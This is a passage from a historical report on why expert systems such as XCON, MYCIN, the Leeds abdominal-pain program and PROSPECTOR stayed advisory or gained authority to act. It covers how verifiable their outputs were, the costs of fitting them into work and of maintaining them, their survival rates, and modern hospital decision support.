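The maker of a diagnostic program can take on the responsibility that usually falls on a doctor, as IDx did with IDx-DR. The FDA authorised the program in April 2018 to examine photographs of the eyes of people with diabetes for retinopathy, a form of damage that can cause blindness. A clinic with no eye specialist takes the photographs, and the program recommends either a referral to a specialist or another test in a year, without a doctor having to interpret the images. In a trial at ten primary care sites, it detected 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not. IDx accepted liability for the program's diagnoses and carried malpractice insurance. This suggests that a contract and insurance could at least partly resolve uncertainty about who would pay for a wrong diagnosis. But IDx accepted responsibility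 for only one diagnosis, and it had trial results to show an insurer how often the program got that diagnosis wrong. MYCIN's builders had only ten meningitis cases and a panel of judges who often disagreed about the right treatment.

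## Did it matter how easily a wrong answer could be detected?

The judges in MYCIN's meningitis test could rely only on professional opinion, and they often disagreed. A technician could check a layout from XCON more easily, because a circuit board either fits its slot or doesn't. Perhaps organisations gave authority only to programs whose mistakes would soon be noticed.

Verifiability, or how easily someone can tell that an output is wrong, has three parts, and a program can have any of them without the others:

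- Someone can check an output before acting on it.
- An error shows soon after someone has acted on the output.
- Someone can trace an error to a particular rule or fact and correct it.

Easy detection of errors clearly favours giving a program authority in two ways. An error that shows quickly is usually easier to correct, and tracing errors helps people improve the program. But when an output is easy to check before it is used, it is also more worthwhile to have a person check it, which could just as well keep the program producing drafts for approval.

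### A layout and a prescription

XCON's layouts did well on all three counts. Editors could compare a drawing with the order, technicians found remaining mistakes when they tried to build the machine, and engineers used the problem reports of 1980 to find the faulty rule or component description. Some errors could still go undetected. A customer whose machine ran slightly slowly because of a poor sequence of circuit boards might never have suspected the layout.

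The choice of an antibiotic is much harder to check. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains why MYCIN's builders rejected the two obvious standards, which were the microbe that the laboratory eventually identified and whether the patient recovered. If MYCIN prescribed for four likely bacteria and the laboratory then found a fifth, so rare that no specialist had thought of it, it would be harsh to call the prescription a mistake. Recovery was also a poor standard, because some patients die despite the best treatment and others recover on the wrong drug. The builders therefore counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if the experts all turned out to be wrong.

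The experts were an unreliable standard too. In the meningitis test, two judges agreed on average only 59% of the time about whether a prescription was acceptable. The judges accepted a little over half of all the prescriptions, so two people choosing at random at that rate would have agreed about 50% of the time. In 22 instances, a judge gave different ratings to identical treatments for the same patient, and in 15, a judge's rating conflicted with the treatment that judge had just proposed. Some judges may have been reacting to the doses, which they were supposed to ignore.

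MYCIN was good at the third part of verifiability, because a doctor could use its WHY and HOW commands to trace a conclusion to the rule behind it. But this is of limited use if nobody can agree that the conclusion was wrong.

### A diagnosis that surgery could check

Tim de Dombal's group at the University of Leeds chose a medical problem where diagnoses could be checked against a firmer standard. A patient with sudden abdominal pain may have appendicitis, which needs an operation before the appendix bursts, or a pain that will go away by itself. Surgeons who operate can usually see the cause, and if they don't operate, the patient either recovers or gets worse. Hasman points out in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that this made the program easier to evaluate.

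The Leeds program had no if-then rules. It used Bayes's theorem, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. In the group's first trial, 28% of the patients had appendicitis and 49% had pain with no identified cause, so before any examination the odds were 28 to 49. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pain moves to the lower right in 70% of appendicitis cases and in 20% of the unexplained ones. For a patient whose pain has moved there, the odds become:

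28 × 0.7 : 49 × 0.2 = 19.6 : 9.8

The odds are 2 to 1 in favour of appendicitis. If the patient has also lost their appetite, which is twice as common in appendicitis, the odds double to 4 to 1. The program did the same calculation for seven diagnoses at once. Like MYCIN's certainty factors, this method can double-count overlapping findings.

The frequencies came from the records of real patients. According to Hasman, the program did markedly worse when the group used doctors' estimates instead. The group also tested which questions different doctors answered the same way, and left out the rest.

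A single wrong diagnosis is hard to trace to a fault in a program like this. If the program gives odds of 4 to 1 for appendicitis, one patient in five with those findings has something else, even if every number in the program is right. To find out whether the frequencies are wrong, someone has to compare the odds with the outcomes of many patients. The Leeds group could do that because they regularly learned the correct diagnoses from surgery and follow-up.

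In the first trial, in 1971, the diagnosis the program rated most likely was right for 91.8% of 304 patients, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. The doctors did not see the program's answers, so the trial could not show whether the program would help them.

### Eight hospitals and 16,737 patients

Fifteen years later, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported on the program's use on small desktop computers in eight British hospitals, with over 250 doctors taking part. The study compared 4,075 patients from before the system arrived with 12,662 from afterwards. The doctor filled in a standard form about each patient, and the computer compared the answers with data on 6,000 earlier patients from 13 countries.

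| Measure | Before | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis was right | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis was right after tests and consultation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix had burst before surgeons removed it | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Operations that found no emergency | 313 a year | 174 a year |
| Decision delayed urgent surgery or endangered the patient | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Patient died | 1.20% | 0.92% |

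The fall in deaths could easily have been due to chance. The other improvements are large, and burst appendices and unnecessary operations matter more to patients than the diagnosis written on a form. Part of the gain in accuracy came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. A blank counted as an error, and the first doctor left the diagnosis blank in 14% of cases before the system was introduced and 2% afterwards.

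Adams and colleagues estimated direct savings of about £5 million a year if the whole National Health Service adopted the system. The equipment cost £2,500 per hospital, plus £500 a year for maintenance. Some hospitals also had a part-time assistant, who cost about £3,000 a year.

### The program or the form?

The forms might have done much of this without a computer, because a doctor with a list of questions is less likely to forget one. Four of the hospitals tested this by splitting 112 doctors into groups. All the doctors used the forms, and some also used the computer, received feedback on their own performance, or both.

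Forms alone raised the accuracy of the first diagnosis from 45.7% to 56.7%, and forms with the computer raised it to 64.8%. By these figures, the forms account for 11 of the 19 percentage points gained, but a fuller statistical analysis by Adams and colleagues found that forms and computers contributed about equally. Where doctors also received feedback, every hospital averaged at least 68%.

The program itself was less accurate than in 1971. Its likeliest diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the cases it handled. The surgical teams were right more often after their tests, though they had more information by then. Some of the program's drop may be because junior doctors now supplied the facts, whereas more experienced surgeons had done so in the first trial.

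Adams and colleagues did not assign patients or hospitals at random, because they thought it impractical and because the aim was to change the doctors. The doctors may therefore have done better simply because somebody was watching. Partly to correct for this, the four hospitals with separate groups started the different aids at different times. The group had already seen such gains fade quickly. During the original Leeds trial, the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%. After the trial closed in August 1972, the figure rose back towards its old level, though it should have stayed down if the surgeons had learned something lasting.

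Graham Sutton, the program's sharpest critic, reviewed the research in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989) and alleged poor trial design, bias and selective reporting. Sutton accepted that patients did better when the system was introduced, but attributed much of the improvement to the forms and some to the feedback, and recommended that future work concentrate on those.

Later that year Sutton tested the program on 6,962 cases from three Scottish hospitals. It was right in 48 to 59% of cases and an amended version in 56 to 62%, while the doctors were right in 65% (Sutton, 1989, *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*). Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. These figures don't fully support that conclusion, because a less accurate adviser can still help if it makes different mistakes from the doctor. The trial in eight hospitals is better evidence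 of whether the program was useful, since it measured what doctors did with its help.

A later study by De Dombal's own group, *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991), compared forms alone, forms with the live program, and forms with a computer teaching package on 12,506 patients at two English hospitals. Forms with the live program worked better than forms alone, which is evidence against Sutton, but forms with the teaching package worked at least as well as forms with the live program. A hospital could therefore get the same benefit by training its doctors beforehand, without using the computer in the emergency department.

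Verifiability has a drawback for expert systems. If the right answer turns up within days, doctors can learn from it as well as programs can, so better feedback leaves a hospital with less need for a program that repeats the same advice for each patient.

### Why few hospitals kept it

Of the 76 doctors who answered a survey after the program's trial in eight hospitals, only four disapproved of it on principle, and nearly all thought it should be more widely available. Yet in 1989 Sutton described it as "little used". In *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, Clyma and Lancaster (1993) followed seven health districts in north-west England that introduced it on trial in 1987. After 12 months, only two were still using it routinely. They interviewed the people involved and blamed a lack of support from senior doctors, the negative attitude of junior doctors, and too little clerical help.

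Time was a problem as well. Hasman estimates that a consultation takes five minutes, or 75 to 100 minutes a day for a doctor with 15 to 20 patients. Even in the trial, doctors ran the program themselves in only 44.5% of the cases where they were supposed to use it, and a research assistant ran it for them in another 30%.

Hasman's other explanation is that doctors are usually sure of themselves. In a test of a different program, for treating fractures, junior doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right less than 60% of the time. A doctor who feels that certain has no reason to spend five minutes using a program, and proof of the mistake comes three days later, after the doctor has already decided not to use it.

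These obstacles had little to do with whether anyone could tell that the program was wrong. Its answers were easier to verify than MYCIN's, and it had been tested in a far larger trial, but it only ever gave advice. Adams and colleagues remarked that the few doctors who were hostile to it had ignored it.

### A forecast that needed a drill

PROSPECTOR's advice was expensive to check. The program, from the research institute SRI, helped geologists judge whether a site was likely to contain ore. Hart, Duda and Einaudi (1978) describe in *PROSPECTOR* how they turned geologists' knowledge of each kind of deposit into a network of rules. A geologist reported what was at the site, with a certainty from −5 to +5. Each piece of evidence had separate ratings for how strongly its presence favoured a deposit and how strongly its absence counted against one.

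A geologist could check the program's reasoning, but testing its forecast required drilling. Drilling is slow and expensive, and one empty hole doesn't refute a forecast, because the ore may be a short distance away. Companies also drill where the signs are good, so they seldom find out what lies beneath a site that the program rated poorly.

A cheaper way to test PROSPECTOR was to run it on deposits that people had already found. Hollister (1983), in *Can Computer Models Aid Exploration*, gave it surface data from Island Copper, a mine in British Columbia, and from other known deposits. In each case it identified the area with the richest ore. These results are encouraging, but they were not quite predictions, because specialists had built the program's models from their knowledge of similar deposits.

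PROSPECTOR's famous test was a real prediction at Mount Tolman in Washington State, where a mining company had already explored part of a molybdenum deposit. The program used the geological data to map the most promising ground, and later drilling found ore in a previously undrilled area it had marked. Campbell, Hollister, Duda and Hart reported this in *Science* in 1982. SRI, summarizing the earlier paper by Hart and colleagues, credits the program with predicting a "hitherto unknown" deposit, which is fair if it means the undrilled part.

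PROSPECTOR could make a correct forecast that only drilling could confirm. But the evidence came from one site already known to contain molybdenum, and two of the four people who reported the result had built the program. Calculating a success rate would require a list of forecasts made before drilling, including the ones that failed. The test also did not show that the company would have missed the ore without the program, since the company's geologists might well have drilled there next.

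The story grew anyway, and according to an online glossary's entry on *PROSPECTOR*, the program helped find a deposit worth $100 million in 1984. That is two years after the report in *Science*, and the entry cites no source for the value. Ore in the ground is also worth much less than the metal in it, because mining it costs money.

According to McCammon's *Numerical Mineral Deposit Models*, development of the original PROSPECTOR ended in 1983. The US Geological Survey built a successor, PROSPECTOR II, and tested it on 124 known deposits in Alaska. Its first choice of deposit type matched that of a panel of eight geologists for 103 of them (83%). MYCIN's builders had also settled for comparing their program's answers with experts' opinions rather than with known correct answers. The method suited PROSPECTOR II better because its job was to classify deposits the way geologists do.

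PROSPECTOR's authority was probably limited because no company could cheaply check how often it was right. But expensive checks don't seem to rule out routine use. Schlumberger's Dipmeter Advisor also interpreted rock that nobody could see, and it became a working tool for specialists.

### Advice on diagnosis and advice on treatment

Later tests of medical programs went beyond abdominal pain. In 1994 Eta Berner and colleagues published a comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of four general diagnostic programs: QMR (the successor to INTERNIST-1), DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. Specialists supplied 105 difficult cases from real patients with known diagnoses. The programs' lists included the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71% of cases, depending on the program.

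Only 19 to 37% of the diagnoses on an average list were relevant to the case, so a doctor given a list of 20 would have had to find the four to seven worth considering. A long list is also hard to prove wrong, because it can contain the right answer without anyone noticing. The programs did suggest about two relevant diagnoses per case that the specialists had not thought of, so they had some value as reminders.

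In 1998 Hunt, Haynes and colleagues reviewed 68 controlled trials of computer advice to doctors. Wyatt (1999), in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, counts 45 trials of advice on treatment or prevention, and the advice clearly improved what doctors did in 33 (73%) of them. Advice on diagnosis did so in only one of five trials. Five trials are very few, but if both kinds of advice were equally likely to work, a result this poor for diagnosis would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

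How easily doctors could check a program's output might explain some of the difference. If a program points out that a patient is due for a vaccination, the doctor can confirm it from the record in seconds, and HELP's warnings about kidney tests were similarly easy to check. A suggested diagnosis may take days of tests to confirm. Wyatt prefers a simpler explanation, that doctors seldom want help with diagnosis. When researchers gave physicians online access to the medical literature, 41% of the physicians' searches were about the choice of treatment and only 6% were about diagnosis. Both explanations could be true, and the trials can't separate them.

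A program can also give good advice and have little effect. Wyatt reports that ACORN, the chest pain adviser at Westminster Hospital, was meant to shorten patients' waits by improving nurses' decisions. It hardly did, because the main cause of the delays was a shortage of beds in the coronary care unit.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

The table puts these cases next to some of the business and laboratory systems.

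| System | Checking an output before acting on it | When an error would show | Degree of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCON in 1980 | An editor could read the layout | During assembly | Draft for approval |
| YES/MVS at night | No operator checked it | Often within minutes | Action alone |
| MAX | An administrator could look again, or order more tests | When the technician found no fault there | Action with referral |
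| CLUES | An underwriter could review the loan | Months or years later, if at all | Action with referral |
| VALAB | A specialist could read the report | Perhaps never | Action with referral |
| Campbell Soup's adviser | A worker could see if it made no sense | When the cooker still didn't work | Advice |
| Leeds program | Only by more tests, surgery or waiting | Within days, usually | Advice |
| PROSPECTOR | Only by drilling | After drilling, if anyone drilled | Advice |

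CLUES, which approved loans, and VALAB, which checked blood results, are the clearest evidence that a program could be given authority even if its errors would not be detected quickly. A bad loan can take years to default, and a default after the borrower loses a job doesn't prove that the approval was a mistake. A wrong blood result that looks plausible may never be noticed.

People could still judge these programs on a batch of cases, even if they could not catch each error, as Valdiguié's team did when it compared VALAB with three pathologists. An organisation that knows a program's error rate can decide whether that rate is acceptable. Organisations would probably not hand over decisions without at least a rough idea of the rate, so this weaker form of verifiability may have been necessary.

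Being able to detect wrong answers easily was not enough to take a system beyond an advisory role. Campbell's workers soon knew whether the cooker was running, and the Leeds doctors usually knew within days which patients had had appendicitis, but both programs remained advisory. Ease of detection also doesn't explain why CLUES could approve mortgages while GENIUS only gave advice, since a bad approval would have taken about as long to discover at either company.

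## Did the cost of fitting a system into work, and of maintaining it, decide?

Many doctors were unwilling to spend five minutes at a keyboard to use the Leeds program, even after it had done well in a trial of over 16,000 patients. Someone has to enter facts into such a program and make time to read the answer, and its knowledge has to be corrected as the subject changes. If this was too much work, a good program could fall out of use before anyone had to decide how much authority to give it.

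### The factory program and the sales program

Digital used two expert systems on the same problem, which allows something close to a controlled comparison. XSEL, the "seller's assistant", helped sales representatives tailor an order to a customer's needs. Polit explains that it then sent the order to XCON for configuration, along with any constraints specific to that customer. Carnegie Mellon did the early design of both programs, and Digital's staff later took them over.

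XCON took over a step that already existed at the plant, whereas XSEL gave a whole sales force new work. Salespeople who could previously list the main parts and leave the details to the plant now had to work through those details at a terminal while trying to make a sale.

Accounts of how the XSEL project went are hard to reconcile. Enid Mumford and Bruce MacDonald wrote a book about it. Their publisher, in a description reproduced by the bookseller Powell's, calls XSEL one of the first successful large-scale expert systems and credits the involvement of users in the design. But Mumford had long argued for involving users and had advised Digital on doing so, and MacDonald worked there, so they were not neutral judges. The description does not specify how many of the sales staff used XSEL, or how often.

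*If We Build It, They Will Come* (Markus and Keil, 1994) gives a gloomier account of an expert system that sounds very like XSEL, though the paper uses invented names for the system and the company, so it is impossible to be sure. The system helped sales representatives at a large computer maker get a configuration right before they quoted a price. The company persisted with it for years, but most of the sales staff did not take it up. They were rewarded for selling, and an accurate configuration did little for them.

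The same problem would have arisen at Digital in any case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a session with XSEL takes half an hour and saves the plant $500 that it would have spent fixing a faulty order. The company gains overall, but the salesperson loses half an hour and gets nothing in return. XCON's success gave salespeople even less reason to use XSEL, because they could expect the plant to catch most mistakes anyway.

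Gill (1996), in *Expert Systems Usage*, looked for this kind of pattern across a set of expert systems from the early and mid-1980s. The idea came from research on job design, which holds that people work more willingly when a job gives them more control or becomes less routine. Gill found that how a system changed its users' tasks was significantly related to whether they still used it years later, in the direction the theory predicts. This is a correlation, and people may also have built better jobs around systems that users liked for other reasons. The pattern fits the plant, where the editor's new title, XCON's "supervisor", suggests a promotion.

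Four insurers had an experience similar to Digital's when they tried to get more than 5,000 salespeople to use a sales program called Profiling. *Knowledge Workers and Radically New Technology*, a study of the four, advises managers to combine many different actions, watch the politics throughout the organisation and manage the project's momentum. Digital needed no such campaign to bring XCON into its first plant, where the program mainly had to suit one editor.

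This evidence concerns whether people used a system, which is separate from whether the system stayed advisory. XSEL would still have been advisory even if every salesperson at Digital had used it every day, because the customer decides what to buy. XCON had run into the same limit in 1980, when people at the plant objected to it adding parts nobody had ordered.

### Running where the data already was

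Companies that bought tools for building expert systems soon wanted them to run on the computers they already had. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an issue of a trade newsletter, estimates that sellers of mainframe tools took in about $22 million in 1989, twice as much as the year before. That came from some 237 sales, averaging roughly $93,000 each. The best-selling tool for personal computers cost $249 and went largely to schools.

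Mainframes held the customer files, orders and accounts, so someone had to copy or retype the facts for a program on a separate machine. Entering facts by hand had also made MYCIN slow to use. Cutter Information Corp. wrote that "The market wants integration" and thought it was probably too late for a small company to launch a general-purpose tool that ran on only one kind of machine. Even for personal computers, many buyers chose whatever matched the mainframe tool they planned to get later. Cutter described its newsletter's method as "less than scientific", and it relied on what vendors chose to disclose, so the direction of these figures is more reliable than their size.

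The staff who ran a company's mainframes could also hold up an expert system. Weitz (1990), in *Managing Expert Systems*, a guide for managers with a case study from Digital, warns of trouble when outsiders build a system and then need the company's computing department to connect it. The department had no part in the design and may not know the programming language. According to the newsletter, most such departments were still sceptical of expert systems in 1990.

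British surveys found few systems in operation. A review of Mumford and MacDonald's book *XSEL's Progress* cites a 1988 report for the Department of Trade and Industry, which found that only four of 16 companies interviewed had a working system. A later survey of British financial firms found none using expert systems commercially, though secrecy may have hidden some, as it had hidden systems from D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* (Coakes, Merchant and Lehaney, 1997) still found very little use, much of it in routine roles, where the facts are most likely to be in a computer already.

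A program also has to be connected to the right machines before it can act. YES/MVS could send commands to a mainframe, while Campbell Soup's adviser had no link to the cooker. Integration is therefore necessary for the higher degrees of authority, but it isn't sufficient. The facts that PUFF and GENIUS needed were already on a computer, and people still made the final decision.

### XCON after Carnegie Mellon

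Digital took about two years to get XCON into the plants, and had to maintain it for as long as it kept changing what it sold. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system. Digital had not planned for this. Most of the people in its first support group were engineers with no background in artificial intelligence, and none of them knew OPS-4, the language XCON was then written in. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain the program on their own.

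When XSEL arrived, the group had no time for a second system, so Digital had to train more people. This persuaded the company to set up a formal programme. Students took a 14-week course in artificial intelligence and then spent nine months as apprentices, building expert systems at a university or in one of Digital's own groups. The training took about a year, roughly as long as the first group had needed to learn by trial and error. It was meant to produce people who could support existing systems rather than researchers.

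Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON's knowledge base had 6,200 rules and estimate that about half of them changed every year. The table shows how the program grew to that size.

| Date | Approximate number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1980 | 850 | KubeDojo |
| When Digital's group could manage alone | 1,000 | Polit |
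| 1982 | 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| 1983 | 2,500 | Polit |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The two figures for 1983 differ widely and may reflect different ways of counting. New products account for much of the growth. By November 1983 XCON could configure every system that Digital sold in significant numbers, and had about 5,500 component descriptions, up from 420 in 1980.

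Changing half of 6,200 rules a year means 3,100 changes, or about a dozen every working day. Weitz reports that about eight people worked full time collecting and coding new knowledge, a figure that seems to date from about 1984. Eight people would have had over 400 rules each by late 1983, up from 170 each in 1980, when five people worked on 850 rules.

Digital could afford this. If each of the eight cost $100,000 a year (an invented but generous figure), upkeep came to $800,000, while even cautious estimates of the savings were in the tens of millions. At that rate, a company whose small system saved $100,000 a year would have lost the whole benefit by employing one person to maintain it. Upkeep costs therefore favoured systems that handled many cases, and these were often the systems that organisations also trusted to act.

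Digital later faced the same problem with other systems. Its repair centre in the Netherlands planned an expert system to guide technicians through diagnosing faulty circuit boards. There were over 500 kinds of board, each with 150 to 250 components, and the technicians had to keep retraining because the hardware kept changing. Weitz lists the cost of that training among the reasons for building the system. But somebody would also have had to describe each new board to the program.

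### Why each rule makes the next one harder

The first few hundred rules in a system were easy to maintain, because each was a small, readable piece of knowledge that somebody could add without touching the rest. The shop freezer example from the start of the report shows what goes wrong as more rules are added.

Rule 2 concludes that a freezer needs defrosting if it is running without cooling and thick frost covers the coil. Suppose somebody has since added a rule that if a freezer needs defrosting, the staff should move the sound food to another one. A year later a new engineer notices that frost often builds up because of a torn door seal, and writes this:

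- IF the freezer is running without cooling,
- AND thick frost covers the coil,
- AND the door seal is torn,
- THEN replace the seal and mark the fault as dealt with.

The new rule is sensible and works as intended. But it has every condition of rule 2 plus one more, so an engine that applies more specific rules first, as XCON's did, will run it before rule 2. The new rule then marks the fault as dealt with, which stops rule 2 from matching. The program never concludes that the freezer needs defrosting, so nobody is told to move the food. The engineer had no reason to read the rule about moving food, which doesn't mention seals, and will discover the problem when the food thaws.

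This is why, as Weitz points out, people can't update an expert system just by adding knowledge. They have to test each addition for its effect on what is already there, and the number of possible effects grows much faster than the number of rules. When XCON grew about sevenfold, from 850 rules to 6,200, the number of pairs of rules that could interfere with each other grew more than fiftyfold, from about 361,000 to about 19 million. These totals greatly overstate the work, because XCON was divided into subtasks and most pairs could never interact.

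Soloway and colleagues report that XCON still performed satisfactorily in 1987 but was becoming harder to change, and that Digital had started to rewrite it in a new language called RIME, short for "R1's implicit made explicit". XCON's rules relied on unwritten assumptions about when they would run and what other rules would already have done. In RIME, developers broke each decision into standard steps, such as proposing the possible actions, ruling some out and carrying out the remaining one. Every rule belonged to one of these steps, so someone adding a rule could see which others it had to work with, instead of relying on the engine to run them in a convenient order.

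The 1987 paper assesses how much easier the rewritten program might be to maintain, but Digital was still writing that program at the time. Two of the paper's three authors, Bachant and Jensen, also had a stake in the answer. The paper is stronger evidence that the old program had serious problems than that the new one would be better, because a company is unlikely to rewrite a working program of 6,200 rules that its factories depend on without a strong reason.

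The Hubble Space Telescope's ground staff met this problem with a much younger system, which converted astronomers' descriptions of the observations they wanted into the detailed settings that schedulers needed. In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) call it one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to become operational. Buchanan had listed about sixty expert systems in use or field test the year before, so either they defined "operational" strictly or the builders of these systems knew little about one another. The ripple-down rules used in Sydney avoided much of the difficulty of maintenance.

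A changing knowledge base also makes it harder to justify giving a system authority. If Digital had counted XCON's mistakes for a year to decide whether to stop checking its layouts, about half the rules would have changed by the end of that year, and even a low count would not have described the program then in use. One way to handle this is to give each new rule a trial period, as General Motors did with Expert Operator. That works if one rule's effects are easy to separate from another's, as they may be for commands to a mainframe. It would be much harder for a computer layout that takes about a thousand steps.

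### What became of the first wave

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) provides the best evidence on how often expert systems lasted. Gill used a telephone survey to trace an important subset of the systems listed in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, and most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. If the rate of loss was constant, about one in five of the remaining systems was lost each year.

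Most of these systems had worked. Gill found that failures to meet technical or economic goals did not explain the short lives of many of them. The most important causes seemed to be these:

- Users did not accept the system.
- The organisation could not keep the people who had developed it.
- The handover from development to maintenance went badly.
- The organisation's priorities changed.

User acceptance is largely an integration problem, while the loss of developers and a bad handover are maintenance problems. Digital got through its own handover because Carnegie Mellon kept helping and the program was worth a year of its engineers' time. A firm whose only knowledge engineer had left for a better job had no such help, and nobody else may have been able to read its program. Changed priorities are harder to explain by these costs, since a new manager can cancel a system that is cheap, integrated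 and up to date.

The economic finding doesn't fit well with the idea that cost decided which systems stayed in use. If integration and upkeep had been too expensive, more of the abandoned systems would probably have missed their financial targets. It seems more likely that the money was there, or could have been, but nobody had the job of keeping the systems going.

Like other lists of published systems, the catalogue probably missed successes that were kept secret and failures that went unreported. People who explain years later why a system was abandoned may prefer to blame management, especially if they built it. The survey also didn't compare expert systems with ordinary business software, some of which companies also drop within five years, so it is hard to say how much worse than usual a survival rate of one third was.

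Vendors gave a more favorable account of the same years. At the beginning of 1990 Cutter Information Corp. counted several hundred medium or large working systems and several thousand smaller ones, and predicted that 1991 and 1992 would be better still. Both accounts can be right if companies were building new systems faster than they dropped old ones. But Cutter's newsletter had forecast sales of 400 mainframe tools and 7,000 mid-sized tools for 1989, and only about 237 and 4,500 were sold. According to Gill, one forecast of a $4 billion market was about ten times too high.

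### Hospitals with the connections in place

Hospitals have since removed much of the obstacle MYCIN's builders complained about. The US government's office for health information technology found that only about 9% of general hospitals had at least a basic electronic record system in 2008. By 2021, 96% had a certified one. A program can now read a patient's test results, drugs and allergies without asking a doctor. If the lack of connections to patient records had kept medical programs advisory, many should be making decisions by now.

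Most doctors in such hospitals see automatic warnings when they prescribe, much as pharmacists at LDS Hospital did in the 1980s. But doctors can usually dismiss the warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Doctors at LDS Hospital had acted on nearly all the warnings that reached them, but a pharmacist had screened those first. Once a hospital has connected everything, sending another warning costs it almost nothing, but reading it takes a doctor several seconds.

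At two Philadelphia teaching hospitals, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a warning that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. Doctors gave up the second drug in 57% of cases, compared with 13.5% in the comparison group, but the hospitals ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. The program had all the connections it required, but it could not recognise the patients for whom the rule was wrong, the same difficulty as in the case of the propped-open freezer door.

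A more recent program shows how much good integration can help an advisory system. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, which the clinic chain Penda Health used in Nairobi. It runs on a large language model from OpenAI instead of rules. It works in the background of the electronic record and interrupts only when it flags a possible mistake. The clinician still makes the decision. The study, which OpenAI helped run, covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients did not report significantly better results.

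Even here the connection was not enough by itself. Korom and colleagues say the results also depended on fitting the program to the clinicians' routine and actively encouraging them to use it. The four insurers' experience had suggested similar advice in the 1990s.

In laboratories in the same kind of hospital, the Turkish and Chinese systems described earlier release most results without anyone reading them, using the same sort of patient data that feeds the warnings on the wards. Both kinds of program are about as well integrated as a hospital program can be, and doctors and technicians use both all day. Integration therefore can't explain why the laboratory programs have the authority to act while the ward programs only advise.
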